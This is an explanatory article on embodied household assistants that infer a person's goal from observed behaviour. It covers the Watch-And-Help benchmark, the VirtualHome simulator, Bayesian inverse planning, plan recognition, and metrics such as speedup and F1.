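# Embodied assistant agents that infer human goals in order to help

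## What it takes to help someone who has not said what they want

An embodied assistant is a robot, or a simulated character in a virtual home, that acts physically alongside a person to help them. Many such systems act only when asked, according to *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026). In another line of research, the assistant has to work out from the person's behaviour what would be useful, without being asked. This work belongs to robotics and automated planning, but it also draws on psychology, which was studying how people read each other's intentions before these robots existed.

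A person in a kitchen takes two forks out of a drawer while a robot stands a few steps away with its hands free. Two forks suggest a meal for two, which needs plates, so the robot could fetch a pair. It could also wait to see where the forks go, or it could ask. But if the plates end up on the wrong table, the person has to move them. Waiting may leave nothing to help with, and a question interrupts someone who is perhaps a minute from finishing. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for home assistants and tests it in simulation, uses almost exactly this scene. The robot cannot tell whether the person is laying the dining table or the coffee table, so it brings two plates and puts them in the person's hands.

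### Goals, beliefs and plans

In this section, "helper" means the robot and "partner" means the person it helps or, in many experiments, a program that stands in for a person. The partner's goal is the state of the world that the partner is trying to bring about, such as a laid table, rather than the walking and carrying that produce it.

A computer needs a way to check whether the world has reached that state, so researchers split a goal into goal predicates, which are statements about the room that are either true or false. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier test by some of the same people, represents two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table as "ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1". Any two plates will do, because a predicate specifies a kind of object, not a particular one. Goals in that test have between two and eight predicates.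 The notation is convenient but leaves out a lot, such as whether the partner is in a hurry or would rather lay the table without help.

The helper can't see the goal, so it keeps a belief over goals, meaning a probability for each possibility. Suppose that after the two forks it gives 0.5 to a dining table for two, 0.4 to a coffee table for two and 0.1 to something that needs no plates. Then fetching plates is useful with probability 0.9, but setting them on the dining table is right with probability only 0.5. Handing the plates to the person provides nearly all of the benefit without having to guess the table, which is the reasoning behind the robot's choice in *NOPA*.

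A situation is partially observable when an agent must act without seeing everything relevant to its choice. A helper in a kitchen cannot see the objects inside closed cupboards or know its partner's goal. *NOPA*, by Puig and colleagues, lets both agents see the whole home, so only the goal is hidden. *Watch-And-Help* keeps the cupboards shut, so each agent has its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about where things are. A helper there can also be useful by accident, because opening a cupboard for no good reason may show the partner the glass she was looking for.

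An agent can use a policy or a planner to turn a belief into movement. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, often learned from practice by a neural network. A planner searches on the spot for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a desired one. People also have policies in the broad sense. One person carries the plates first and another starts with the glasses, and a helper that does not know its partner's habit will sometimes reach for the same plate.

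Nearly all early tests of such home helpers took place in simulators, which are programs that compute what each action does to a virtual home. Simulators are cheap and safe, and they let a researcher run the same evening twice, once with the helper and once without, which is impossible in a real home.

### Observe, infer, decide, revise

Children can do much of this before they have much language. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, showed 24 infants aged 18 months an adult having trouble with something, across ten tasks. In one task, the adult had his hands full of magazines and bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet, and infants opened the doors for him. In the control version, he bumped into the doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet, and infants were significantly less likely to open them. The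 bump was much the same in both versions, so the infants must have been responding to what he was trying to do.

Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, and 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child or mentioned a problem. In four of the ten tasks, however, infants took the helpful action no more often when the adult needed help than when he did not. Three young chimpanzees, given similar tasks, helped reliably only when a human was reaching for an object. Warneken and Tomasello suspect that an outstretched arm makes a goal unusually easy to infer, so a robot that does well on a test with many reaching tasks may do worse when goals are less obvious.

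*Watch-And-Help*, by Puig and colleagues, opens with this study and sets machines a version of the same challenge. According to the psychologists, helping requires an understanding of the other's goal and of the obstacle, as well as a motive to help. Designers try to write the motive into a robot's objective. The robot must work out the goal and the obstacle anew in each new setting, repeating four steps for as long as its partner is busy.

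The helper first observes its partner and surroundings. In a simulator, it can read a list of objects, their positions and the partner's last action, but a real robot has to work these out from its cameras. The helper then infers the partner's goal by shifting its belief towards goals that would explain what the partner just did. For example, someone who walks past the fruit bowl to the dishwasher is probably not about to put apples in the fridge. Updating this belief while the partner is still acting is called online inference.

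However confident a helper is about the goal, it must still decide whether and how to act. Even when the partner almost certainly needs the plates, fetching them may not be worthwhile if the partner is standing right next to them. A helper that is unsure of the goal may still find an action that is useful under most of the possibilities, such as fetching the two plates. The helper can always do nothing or, if it can talk, ask what the partner wants.

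After acting, the helper revises its guess about the partner's goal. The partner's reaction to what the helper did is new evidence, often better than what came before. Puig and colleagues give the example of a partner who corrects something the helper has done, which suggests that the helper inferred the wrong goal. Sometimes the helper also has to undo its own action. In one episode of *NOPA*, the helper has picked up another fork when it concludes that the table needs no more, so it puts the fork back where it came from.

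### Three levels of assistance

How much a helper must work out depends on what it knows at the start. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) sort assistance into levels by which information is missing.

At their level 0, reactive assistance, the helper knows both the partner's goal and the partner's policy. An assembly line comes close, because the product and the order of work are fixed. At level 1, collaborative assistance, the helper knows the goal but has to learn how this partner pursues it. At level 2, unprompted assistance, the helper knows neither. The kitchen scene is at level 2. If the person had announced "I'm laying the dining table for two: forks, plates, glasses", it would have dropped to level 1, and the robot would only have had to keep out of the way and guess which item came next.

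The levels rank how little a robot knows, and a robot at level 0 may well be more useful than one at a higher level. The case for level 2 is that giving instructions is itself work. Patel and Chernova cite research on household labour and on how people want to interact with robots, and argue that only unprompted assistance fully relieves the user of the burden of delegating. They also say that exact knowledge of the goal is realistic only in industrial settings with repetitive tasks. This is more plausible than it sounds, because even when people tell a robot what they want, the request usually leaves much of the goal open. "Lay the table", for example, doesn't specify the number of places or the kind of glass. Much of what looks like level 1 in a home is therefore probably level 2 with the request as a hint.

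A Level 2 helper can also work on the goal its partner is pursuing now or prepare for one she has not begun, such as making the coffee she has every morning at eight. In both cases it needs a set of possible goals to choose from, which could be as narrow as "pick up an apple" or as broad as "make breakfast". If the goals are too broad, the helper cannot tell which breakfast she wants, and if they are too narrow, it misses that her actions are part of making a meal. In most of the research the designers supply the set, and Patel and Chernova found no earlier work in which a robot assembled its own.

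### What a helper is worth

Patel and Chernova judge a helper by comparing how the day turned out with how it would have gone without the helper, rather than by how much the helper does.

Their measure has two ingredients. Every goal that the partner completes has a value, which depends on circumstances: a cooked meal is worth more to someone who is hungry. Every action has a cost, such as physical effort. The helper's actions have costs too, in wear and battery charge, though researchers often set these to zero. Write V for the total value of the completed goals and C for the total cost of everyone's actions. Then

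ΔV = V with the helper − V without the helper

ΔC = C with the helper − C without the helper

net worth = ΔV − ΔC

In an invented example, a laid table is worth 20 units, and the partner would need ten actions, at a cost of one unit each, to lay it alone. A helper that fetches the plates and saves three of those actions leaves the value unchanged and lowers the cost by 3, so its net worth is 3. It gets no credit for the table because the partner would have laid it anyway. If the partner also uses the time saved to water the plants, a goal worth 5 that takes two actions, then ΔV is 5, ΔC is −3 + 2 = −1, and the helper's net worth rises to 6. If the helper instead puts the plates on the coffee table and the partner needs two extra actions to get them back, its net worth is −2, which is worse than the zero it would score by doing nothing.

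Unprompted help is judged by what the partner values, which can differ from what the partner is doing at the moment. Patel and Chernova imagine a user who steps into the road without having seen an oncoming car. The user's immediate goal is to cross, but a good helper should not help with that. The authors regard unprompted assistance as a problem of value alignment, the general problem of getting AI systems to act on what people value. The assistant has no assigned task to check its work against, so it can only check against what the partner values. The authors do see one advantage for a household robot over a general-purpose chatbot, because the robot serves a few people in one place and can get to know them well.

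The measure is hard to apply because nobody can directly measure V or C in a person, and outside a simulator nobody can observe how the same evening would have gone without the helper. Patel and Chernova themselves instead count a simulated user's actions when they test household robots.

### Speedup and F1

Most experiments therefore use simpler measures, such as speedup. Speedup is the time the partner needs alone, divided by the time needed with the helper, minus one. If laying the table takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help, the speedup is 100/80 − 1 = 0.25. A speedup of 0 means the helper made no difference, and 1 means it halved the time. If the helper slows the job to 125 steps, the speedup is −0.2.

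Speedup measures only how much time a helper saves. When Puig and colleagues stopped their helper from returning objects that the task did not need, the speedup fell only marginally, but the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home, which anyone living there would notice.

The F1 score measures whether the helper had the right idea. It combines precision, the share of the helper's predictions that were correct, with recall, the share of the true items that the helper predicted:

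F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the goal is two plates, two forks and two glasses on the table, six items in all. The helper predicts two forks, one plate and a bowl. Three of its four predictions are right, so precision is 0.75. It found three of the six goal items, so recall is 0.5. The F1 score is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

F1 scores in this field measure different things. Puig and colleagues compute F1 over goal predicates, as in the example, so their score measures inference. Patel and Chernova compute it over actions. They count an action as a correct prediction if the partner could skip it because the robot had already done it, as a false prediction if the partner had to undo or correct what the robot did, and as a miss if the partner still did it unaided. F1 weights false predictions and misses equally, which is reasonable for guesses but strange for actions. If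 the robot fails to fetch a plate, the partner is no worse off than without a robot, but if it puts the plate on the wrong table, the partner has extra work. An F1 score over actions therefore needs a separate count of disruption, which Patel and Chernova provide.

### Mistakes that move things

When a chatbot misjudges what its user wants, the user can ignore the text it produces. A helper with arms that makes the same mistake puts objects, or itself, in the wrong place. In *Watch-And-Help*, the helpers sometimes unintentionally stood in their partner's way because they did not plan around the partner's path. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a study of risks and policy, note that software without a body can also do harm by misinterpreting a goal, but not directly in the physical world. Embodied systems can "hit, cut, bump" by accident. Some of these errors take little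 work to reverse, but others, like a broken glass or an injury, are irreversible, so a helper should not plan as if all wrong guesses were equally bad.

A robot can also infer a person's goal correctly and still fail to help. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, traces how faults and attacks spread between layers of a robot's hardware and software until they have physical consequences. Many of these faults and attacks have nothing to do with inferring what a person wants. Robots are also still limited in their ability to do the chores themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56% of trials of chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them.

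## Setting up the test: Watch-And-Help in a simulated home

A real robot that puts a plate in the wrong place may have misjudged what the person wanted or just lost its grip. In a simulator the grip doesn't fail, so a misplaced plate means a bad decision. *Watch-And-Help* and several later tests of home assistants run in the same simulator, VirtualHome, and its design determines much of what they can and cannot measure.

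### The simulated home

Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) created *VirtualHome* because they wanted a record of household chores detailed enough for a robot to follow. They asked online workers to describe everyday activities, then turn the descriptions into programs with a drag-and-drop tool adapted from one that teaches children to code. Each program is a list of steps that name an action and the objects it involves. For example, the steps for watching television are to walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down and watch. Someone describing this to a friend would probably leave out the walking. The workers wrote 2,821 programs with an average of 11.6 steps. Other workers checked a sample of 100 and judged 64% of them complete, while 8% lacked a crucial step, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

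The researchers used a video-game engine to act out the programs. They furnished six virtual homes with an average of 357 objects each and animated the 12 most common actions, including walking, grabbing and opening. The character in these homes was alone and had complete information about where everything was.

VirtualHome-Social, the extension of VirtualHome that Puig and colleagues built for *Watch-And-Help*, lets several characters act at once in any of seven apartments, and a person can control one of them. Each character sees only the objects in its current room that aren't inside closed containers.

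The experiments use a scene graph instead of the camera images that the simulator can also supply. The graph describes the home as a network, with a node for every object and, according to VirtualHome's documentation, edges for the relationships between them. If plate 12 is on dinner table 31, an edge labelled "on" connects the two nodes. The numbers let an agent grab a particular plate. They also make it easy to check a goal predicate, since the simulator only has to count the plates with an "on" edge to the table.

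Agents can walk, grab, put, open and close, as well as make smaller movements such as turning. Walking covers at most one metre per step, so a trip to another room takes many steps. An agent has on average 167 possible actions at each step, which would give more than 10²² possible sequences of ten steps. No program can try them all, so the planners in this test first choose what to achieve and then work out how.

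VirtualHome is still in use. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, a 2026 paper on agents that adapt to changing surroundings, runs experiments in a version with 20 house layouts.

### A partner that plans for itself

A test of helping needs a partner who behaves sensibly, responds to what the helper does and is available for thousands of episodes. Puig and colleagues wrote a program to act as this partner. It is given a goal but has to find the objects it needs.

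The program has a list of the objects that exist and keeps a probability for each place where each one might be. At first all places are equally likely. Suppose a wine glass could be in a drawer, the fridge, a cabinet or on the counter, with a probability of 1/4 each. If the partner opens the cabinet and finds only an apple, the probability for the cabinet drops to zero and the other three rise to 1/3. The partner then uses these probabilities to draw one complete guess about where everything in the home is, say with the glass in the drawer, and plans as if the guess were true. It keeps the guess until it sees something that contradicts it, because drawing a new one at every step could make it set off for the drawer and turn towards the fridge a moment later.

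Planning happens on two levels. The upper level picks the next goal predicate to work on, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search builds a tree of possible futures, with the present situation at the root and a branch for each choice. Each round starts at the root and follows promising branches until it reaches a situation with untried choices, where it adds a new branch. From there it plays the episode forward quickly, often with random choices, and uses the result to update the average score of every branch on the path. After many rounds, the program typically takes the branch from the root that it has tried most often.

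The search has to divide its effort between branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried. A common rule is to follow the branch with the highest value of

average result + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried this branch, N is the number of times it has tried all the branches at that point, and c sets how much it favours exploration. Take c = 1 and N = 20. If fetching a plate has an average of 0.6 over 16 tries, its value is about 1.03. If fetching a glass has an average of 0.5 over only 4 tries, its value is about 1.37, so the search looks at the glass next, despite its lower average.

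The lower level uses regression planning, which works backwards from the chosen predicate. To put a glass in the dishwasher, the partner must be at the dishwasher with the glass in its hand. Before that it must grab the glass, and before that walk to it. Walking is possible now, so the search stops and the partner starts walking.

The partner carries out only this first action, then looks around and plans again, which takes about 0.05 seconds. If the helper has meanwhile put a plate on the table, the new plan no longer includes that plate. The partner's plans are reasonable but not the best possible, and the researchers can make them better or worse by changing the number of search rounds. They also added a rule that makes the partner close cupboards it has finished with, because people usually do.

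### Watch once, then help somewhere else

Each task has two stages. In the Watch stage, the helper receives one recording of the partner doing a chore alone. In the Help stage, the two are together in a different apartment, where the partner has the same goal and the helper must help the partner finish sooner. The objects are in new places, so copying the recorded movements would be useless. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a 2026 review, describes this pairing of stages as the test's core innovation because the collaboration tests whether the helper understood what it watched.

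Every goal comes from one of five activities, which together use 30 types of predicate.

| Activity | Objects | Where they belong | Predicate types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the dinner table | plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | dinner table | 4 |
| Put groceries away | cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine | fridge | 7 |
| Prepare a meal | the same foods and drinks, plus a coffee pot | dinner table | 8 |
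| Wash dishes | plates, forks, water glasses, wine glasses | dishwasher | 4 |
| Read with a snack | cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine, a book | coffee table; the partner sits on the sofa holding the book | 7 |

The same objects appear in several activities. A partner holding an apple could be about to put it in the fridge, on the dinner table or on the coffee table, so a helper that identifies the object still has to work out where it will go.

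Watch-And-Help has 1,011 training tasks, plus 5,303 extra recordings for practice at inferring goals. Its two test sets have 100 tasks each, all with combinations of predicates that do not occur in training. The Help stages of both test sets include two apartments that the helper has never encountered. Each goal in the first test set belongs to a single activity, while goals in the second mix two, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. An episode succeeds as soon as every goal predicate is true and fails if that does not happen within 250 steps.

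Puig and colleagues measure success rate, speedup, and a reward that combines the two. Each step subtracts 0.004 from the reward and success adds 1, so finishing after 100 steps gives 0.6 and running out of time gives −1.

### Reading the goal from a recording

The helper's goal classifier is a neural network. For each step of the recording, a Transformer, which relates every item in its input to every other item, encodes the visible objects and their states. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processes these encodings in order, carrying information forward from earlier steps. The system averages the LSTM's output over the whole recording and passes it to 30 small classifiers, one for each predicate type. Each classifier estimates a count, such as zero, one or two plates on the dinner table.

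On single activities, the classifier reached a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.96, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for chance. It missed very little, but about one in seven of its predictions was wrong, and a helper acting on those would fetch things nobody wanted. A model given only the last moment of the recording had a lower precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.75. This may be partly because a laid table does not show which items were there from the start.

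Both figures rose to 0.99 when the classifier received the partner's actions as input instead of the state of the room. In the simulator, each action identifies its object, so a list of everything the partner grabbed and put down is nearly a list of the goal predicates. The figures also depend on the recordings, which were produced by a planner, according to Puig and colleagues' code documentation. The classifier therefore never had to process the behavior of a person who interrupts a task, for example to answer the phone.

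On mixed activities, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.64, so the F1 score fell from about 0.90 to 0.66. The classifier had seen each predicate in training, but it had apparently learned which ones go together, and it did badly when a goal combined dishes with groceries. People often mix chores, so this is probably the more informative of the two tests.

### How much the helpers helped

The researchers compared four helpers and two oracles. The planning helper uses the same two-level planner as the partner, but with its own view of the home and its own beliefs about where things are. In the hybrid helper, a policy learned by trial and error chooses the predicate, and regression planning finds the actions. A third helper learned both levels by trial and error, and a fourth acts at random. Both oracles give the helper the true goal and full knowledge of the home, and one also gives the partner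 full knowledge.

These results are from 2020 and come from small networks trained for this one test, so they show where the field started rather than what current systems can do. Planning worked best. With inferred goals, both the planning helper and the hybrid saved the partner time on single activities. The planning helper did even better when it was given the true goal, partly because it then also predicted which predicate the partner was about to work on and chose a different one.

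The fully learned helper was no better than the random one. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it where it belonged, even though its training included 26,000 episodes of practice at this. The partner did not do significantly better or worse with the random helper than alone.

On mixed activities, the partner finished 95.4% of tasks within the limit when working alone and 88.6% with the planning helper. The helper still saved time on average, with a speedup of 0.21, but that figure doesn't reflect the drop in completed tasks. A partner who cares more about finishing than about speed might prefer to work alone. Puig and colleagues attribute the helper's weaker performance here to the less accurate goal inference.

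A helper can also cause trouble while pursuing the right goal. In one episode, the partner has seen an apple in a cabinet and plans to come back for it. The helper takes the apple in the meantime, and the partner, who did not see this, walks back to an empty cabinet.

### A capable helper with the wrong goal

In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave the planning helper a random goal. It had the same planner and view of the home, and could find and move things just as well, but it now made the partner's job harder, often by undoing what the partner had already done. The two conflicted in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of those where the partner was putting groceries away or preparing a meal. In this test, food can belong in three places and crockery in only two, which may explain part of the difference.

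An example in Puig and colleagues' conference slides shows how this happens. The partner's goal is to have one glass and two forks on the table, and the helper's goal is to have a glass in the dishwasher. After the partner puts the glass on the table, the helper moves it to the dishwasher. The partner's goal is now one glass short, so it replans and brings the glass back. Neither goal stays satisfied, so the two programs can keep moving the same glass until the 250 steps run out.

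The fully learned helper seldom managed to put anything in its target location, so it left the partner little to undo. The planning helper with a random goal did harm because it could carry out that goal. Better planning makes a helper with the right goal more useful, but it also makes one with the wrong goal more disruptive, so accurate goal inference becomes more important as planning improves.

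The 40% comes from a helper given a random goal, which is much further from the truth than the classifier's usual mistake, which might be one glass too many. It therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary helper would get in the way. Conflicts also last in this setup because the helper settles on a goal before it starts and never reconsiders, even if the glass keeps coming back, and the partner has no way to tell it to stop. VirtualHome-Social can pass messages between agents, but Puig and colleagues left direct communication and updating the goal during the task for future work.

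### People in the partner's place

All these results depend on the built-in partner being a fair substitute for a person, so the researchers ran two experiments in which people controlled the partner's character. They chose 30 tasks, six from each activity. Participants saw the exact goal and were told to finish as quickly as possible. They had the same limited view as the program, and they acted by clicking on a visible object and picking an action from a menu.

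In the first experiment, six people worked without a helper, and two of them did each task. They were slightly more efficient than the built-in partner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Eight other people watched replays and rated how human-like the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 5. The built-in partner averaged 3.38 and the people averaged 3.72, which was also not a significant difference. Some raters commented that the built-in partner occasionally searched the rooms in an odd order.

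The second experiment had 12 participants and 90 trials. In each trial, a participant worked with one of three helpers: the planning helper, the hybrid, or the planning helper with a random goal. The participant then rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how well it knew the goal, how helpful it was, and how much they would trust it to do its job. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the built-in partner, and the ratings agreed with the measured performance.

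People did outperform the program when the helper had a random goal. They succeeded more often and earned significantly higher reward (p = 0.03). In one trial, the helper kept trying to put a wine glass in the dishwasher while the participant needed it on the dinner table. The program, given the same task, got stuck in a loop over the glass. The participant noticed the conflict, put everything else on the table first, and came back for the glass at the end.

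This worked partly because of how the test defines success. The episode ends as soon as all the predicates are true, so the glass only has to be on the table for one step. In a real home, the helper could take it away again before anyone sat down. The participant also did extra work to get around the helper, which was meant to reduce their effort.

For the two helpers with inferred goals, Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between helping people and helping the program, and they conclude that the program is a reasonable stand-in for people. The evidence is fairly weak, because a comparison over 30 tasks can miss a moderate difference, and the p-value for the planning helper was 0.1. The menu and the instruction to hurry also gave people little chance to behave differently from the program. The program is probably adequate for ranking helpers that are roughly right about the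 goal. It is a poor substitute for people when a helper is badly wrong, because it does not change its approach as they do.

### What the test leaves out

The helper reads a scene graph, so it never has to interpret images. The first VirtualHome paper tested a model on recognising actions in the simulator's own video. The model identified both the action and its objects in 24% of two-second clips from homes it had trained on and in 11% of clips from new homes.

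Vision systems have improved much since then, but working out from video what a person has done, and what should happen next, remains difficult. In *WatchAct*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed real people handling objects and gave each video to nine AI models with an instruction, such as to put everything back where it came from. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a workable plan in 36.8% of cases, compared with 97.1% for human annotators. These scores are not directly comparable with those from *Watch-And-Help*, because the tasks differ and the *WatchAct* models were given an instruction. But they suggest that the symbolic input in *Watch-And-Help* made goal inference look easier than it would be for a robot in a kitchen.

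The test goals and the classifier's predictions are also limited to the 30 predicate types. If a partner wanted candles on the table, or the good plates instead of the everyday ones, the helper couldn't represent that goal. It also couldn't recognise that the goal was outside its list, so it would act on its best guess from the 30 types. The test doesn't cover differences in partners' physical abilities, either. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has the helper watch first and help afterwards, but its helper already knows the goal and has to infer which movements a partly disabled robot partner cannot make.

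Finally, the partner's goal never changes. The helper first watches a recording of the whole chore, and the partner then pursues exactly the same goal, including the number of each object. In a real home, a person might get out two plates and then learn that a third guest is coming, and the helper would seldom have a complete recording of the task beforehand. A later version, Online Watch-And-Help, drops the recording, so the helper must infer the goal while the partner is working. *MindZero* (2026) uses this version to test household assistance. Another variant, Communicative Watch-And-Help, keeps the 250-step limit and lets the agents send each other short messages. However, *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes the agents as working towards a common goal assigned at the start, so neither has to infer what the other wants.

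## Working out a goal from observed actions

A helper that has no recording of the whole chore needs a rule for updating its beliefs about its partner's goal after each action the partner takes. One approach uses a rule from probability theory, with the numbers supplied by a planner. A faster approach trains a neural network to predict the goal directly from the partner's behaviour.

### Bayes' rule for goals

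There are two ways to write the probability that a partner has a certain goal and also takes certain actions. One starts from the goal and the other from the actions, and they must give the same answer:

P(goal) × P(actions | goal) = P(actions) × P(goal | actions)

The bar means "given". The helper wants the last term, so it divides both sides by P(actions):

P(goal | actions) = P(goal) × P(actions | goal) / P(actions)

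This is Bayes' rule. P(actions) is the same for every goal, so it only scales the results so that they add up to 1. The belief in a goal is therefore proportional to its prior (how probable the goal was before the partner acted) times its likelihood (how probable the actions are for someone with that goal).

Suppose a helper considers three goals, and its partner takes a fork and then walks to the table.

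| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of taking a fork | Belief after the fork | Likelihood of walking to the table | Belief after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Load the dishwasher | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Get a snack | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

For the fork, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.015. Dividing each by their sum, 0.335, gives the new beliefs. These become the priors for the next action, so the helper can update as it watches without recalculating from the first action. The fork almost rules out the snack but does little to separate the other two goals, since people also handle forks when they load a dishwasher. The helper can tell those two goals apart when the person walks to the table.

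### Where the likelihoods come from

The likelihoods in this table are invented. A working system gets them from a planner, which estimates the total effort the partner would need to reach each goal if she started with each available action. The less effort a goal would take after a given first action, the more likely that action should be for someone pursuing that goal. Researchers call this inverse planning because a planner normally works from a goal to actions, while the helper infers a goal from actions.

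People don't always take the best action, so these methods usually assume softmax choice, in which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), which deals with inferring goals when there is no fixed list of them, uses this form:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the action) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

The cost of an action is the estimated cost of the shortest path to the goal that begins with that action, and β is the rationality parameter. For example, the partner might want to lay the table and have three possible actions, which would let her finish in 10, 11 or 12 steps. With β = 1, she takes them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3, she takes the best one 95% of the time, and with β = 0 she chooses at random.

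A helper that assumes a high β infers the goal quickly because it treats each action as strong evidence, but a single careless step by the partner can mislead it badly. With a low β, it is less affected by mistakes but takes longer to infer the goal.

### Testing the idea on people

A woman walking down a street stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and started the next. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned these explanations into three models and compared them with human judgement. In the simplest model, the goal is fixed and any odd movement is noise. In the second, the goal has a small probability of changing after any action. The third allows one subgoal on the way to a fixed final goal.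 They also tested a rule of thumb that uses only the last move and picks the goal it headed towards.

Sixteen people watched dots, described to them as aliens, move through mazes with three marked goals. The animation paused partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the path up to its last pause and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. These are the correlations with the average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

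| Model | Goal at the moment of the pause | Earlier goal, judged in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People also considered routes the alien had not taken. If the alien walked round a wall that had a gap offering a shortcut to goal B, people thought B was less likely to be its goal. If the wall was solid, people could infer little from the same walk, because the alien would have had to go round the wall to reach B too.

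The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model, because in most mazes the last move points toward the goal. It failed where the last move fitted two goals equally well. In those cases, people used the earlier part of the path and rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, as did the planning models. The fixed-goal models had low hindsight scores partly because a model with one goal for the whole path has to give the same answer at every point along it.

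### Ordinary planners as goal recognisers

A kitchen is a much larger setting than a maze with three goals. Earlier programs for recognising plans in such settings mostly relied on libraries of plans written by hand. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a description of what each action requires and changes. A lightly modified planner can construct plans from this description. For each goal, it finds an optimal plan and the best plan that includes the observed actions in order. The goal stays on the list only if the second plan is also optimal.

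In one example, six lettered blocks stand in a tower and someone is rearranging them to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". She takes T off A, takes R off E, and picks up T again. Spelling each word takes at least 14 moves from the starting position, but only "tray" can be spelled in 14 moves that include all three of her actions, so it is the only goal left.

This test gives no probabilities, and it assumes that people never waste a step. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner describe a person who wanders across a grid towards one of six goals, on a path that isn't part of a shortest route to any of them. The test would reject all six goals, including the one she reaches.

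Their solution was to ask how much extra the observed actions cost under each goal. The planner finds the cheapest plan that includes them and the cheapest plan that doesn't, and the difference Δ between the two costs gives the likelihood:

P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Six steps into the walk, Δ is about 3.17 for goal A and 0.83 for goal C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 and 0.30, so the walk so far is more than seven times as likely under goal C as under goal A. By the eleventh step, the correct goal, E, is clearly the most likely.

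The method needs only two runs of an unmodified planner per goal, but the choice of planner matters for helping in real time. On a set of kitchen problems with three possible goals, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan took between 78 and 488 seconds on average. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under two seconds and ranked the true goal first, alone or in a tie, just as often.

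### People who plan only a little way ahead

Softmax choice treats a mistake as a slip in carrying out a good plan. But many mistakes come from the plan itself, as when someone carries plates to the table before noticing that yesterday's newspapers are still on it. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) therefore model the planning itself as error-prone. In their model, a person searches through a limited number of possible situations, picks a promising one, carries out the steps that lead there, and plans again when the steps run out or something unexpected happens.

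The observer then has to guess both the goal and the unfinished plan, which leaves too many combinations to check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of guesses. Each guess here is a goal with a partial plan. Each new observation raises the weight of guesses that predicted it and lowers the weight of the rest. The filter occasionally drops the weakest guesses, and it can bring back a discarded goal if the person now seems close to reaching it. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, which saves most of the computation.

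They tested this in mazes where a character needs keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. In one maze, the character heads for the blue gem, realises that it needs a second key, and turns back to get it. In another, it uses up its key on the first door and can never reach the blue gem. The method inferred that blue was the goal in both cases. Over ten such paths, its estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with those of human observers, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model, although only eight people took part. The softmax model did badly on the path that doubles back because it allows for random slips, which make undoing a step fairly likely whatever the goal. Turning round was therefore only weak evidence against its first guess, the yellow gem.

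Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method needed about three seconds of computing time in the key mazes, while the standard softmax method spent about 55 minutes on preparation and still did no better than chance. Three quarters of the way along a path, their method ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases. A softmax version that was given the paths in advance, which no real helper could have, reached 80%. Many of the test paths came from the same planning model that their method assumes, which makes the task easier. But on paths produced by five volunteers, their method reached 79% in the key mazes and 73% in a word-building task.

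### Going straight from behaviour to a goal

*Watch-And-Help* infers goals with a neural network that contains no planner and gives its answer in a single pass. Puig and colleagues write in *NOPA* that such networks are fast and, with plenty of training data, do well on simple tasks such as predicting where a pedestrian is heading. Inverse planning often does better in unfamiliar situations but becomes slow when there are many possible goals.

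A plausible cause of the difference in unfamiliar situations is that a planner can recalculate for a new layout. If someone moves the dinner table into the next room, it works out the new routes and updates the likelihoods. A network adjusts only if its training data were varied enough for it to learn how layout affects behaviour. But the planner needs a correct description of what people can do in the home and how much effort each action takes.

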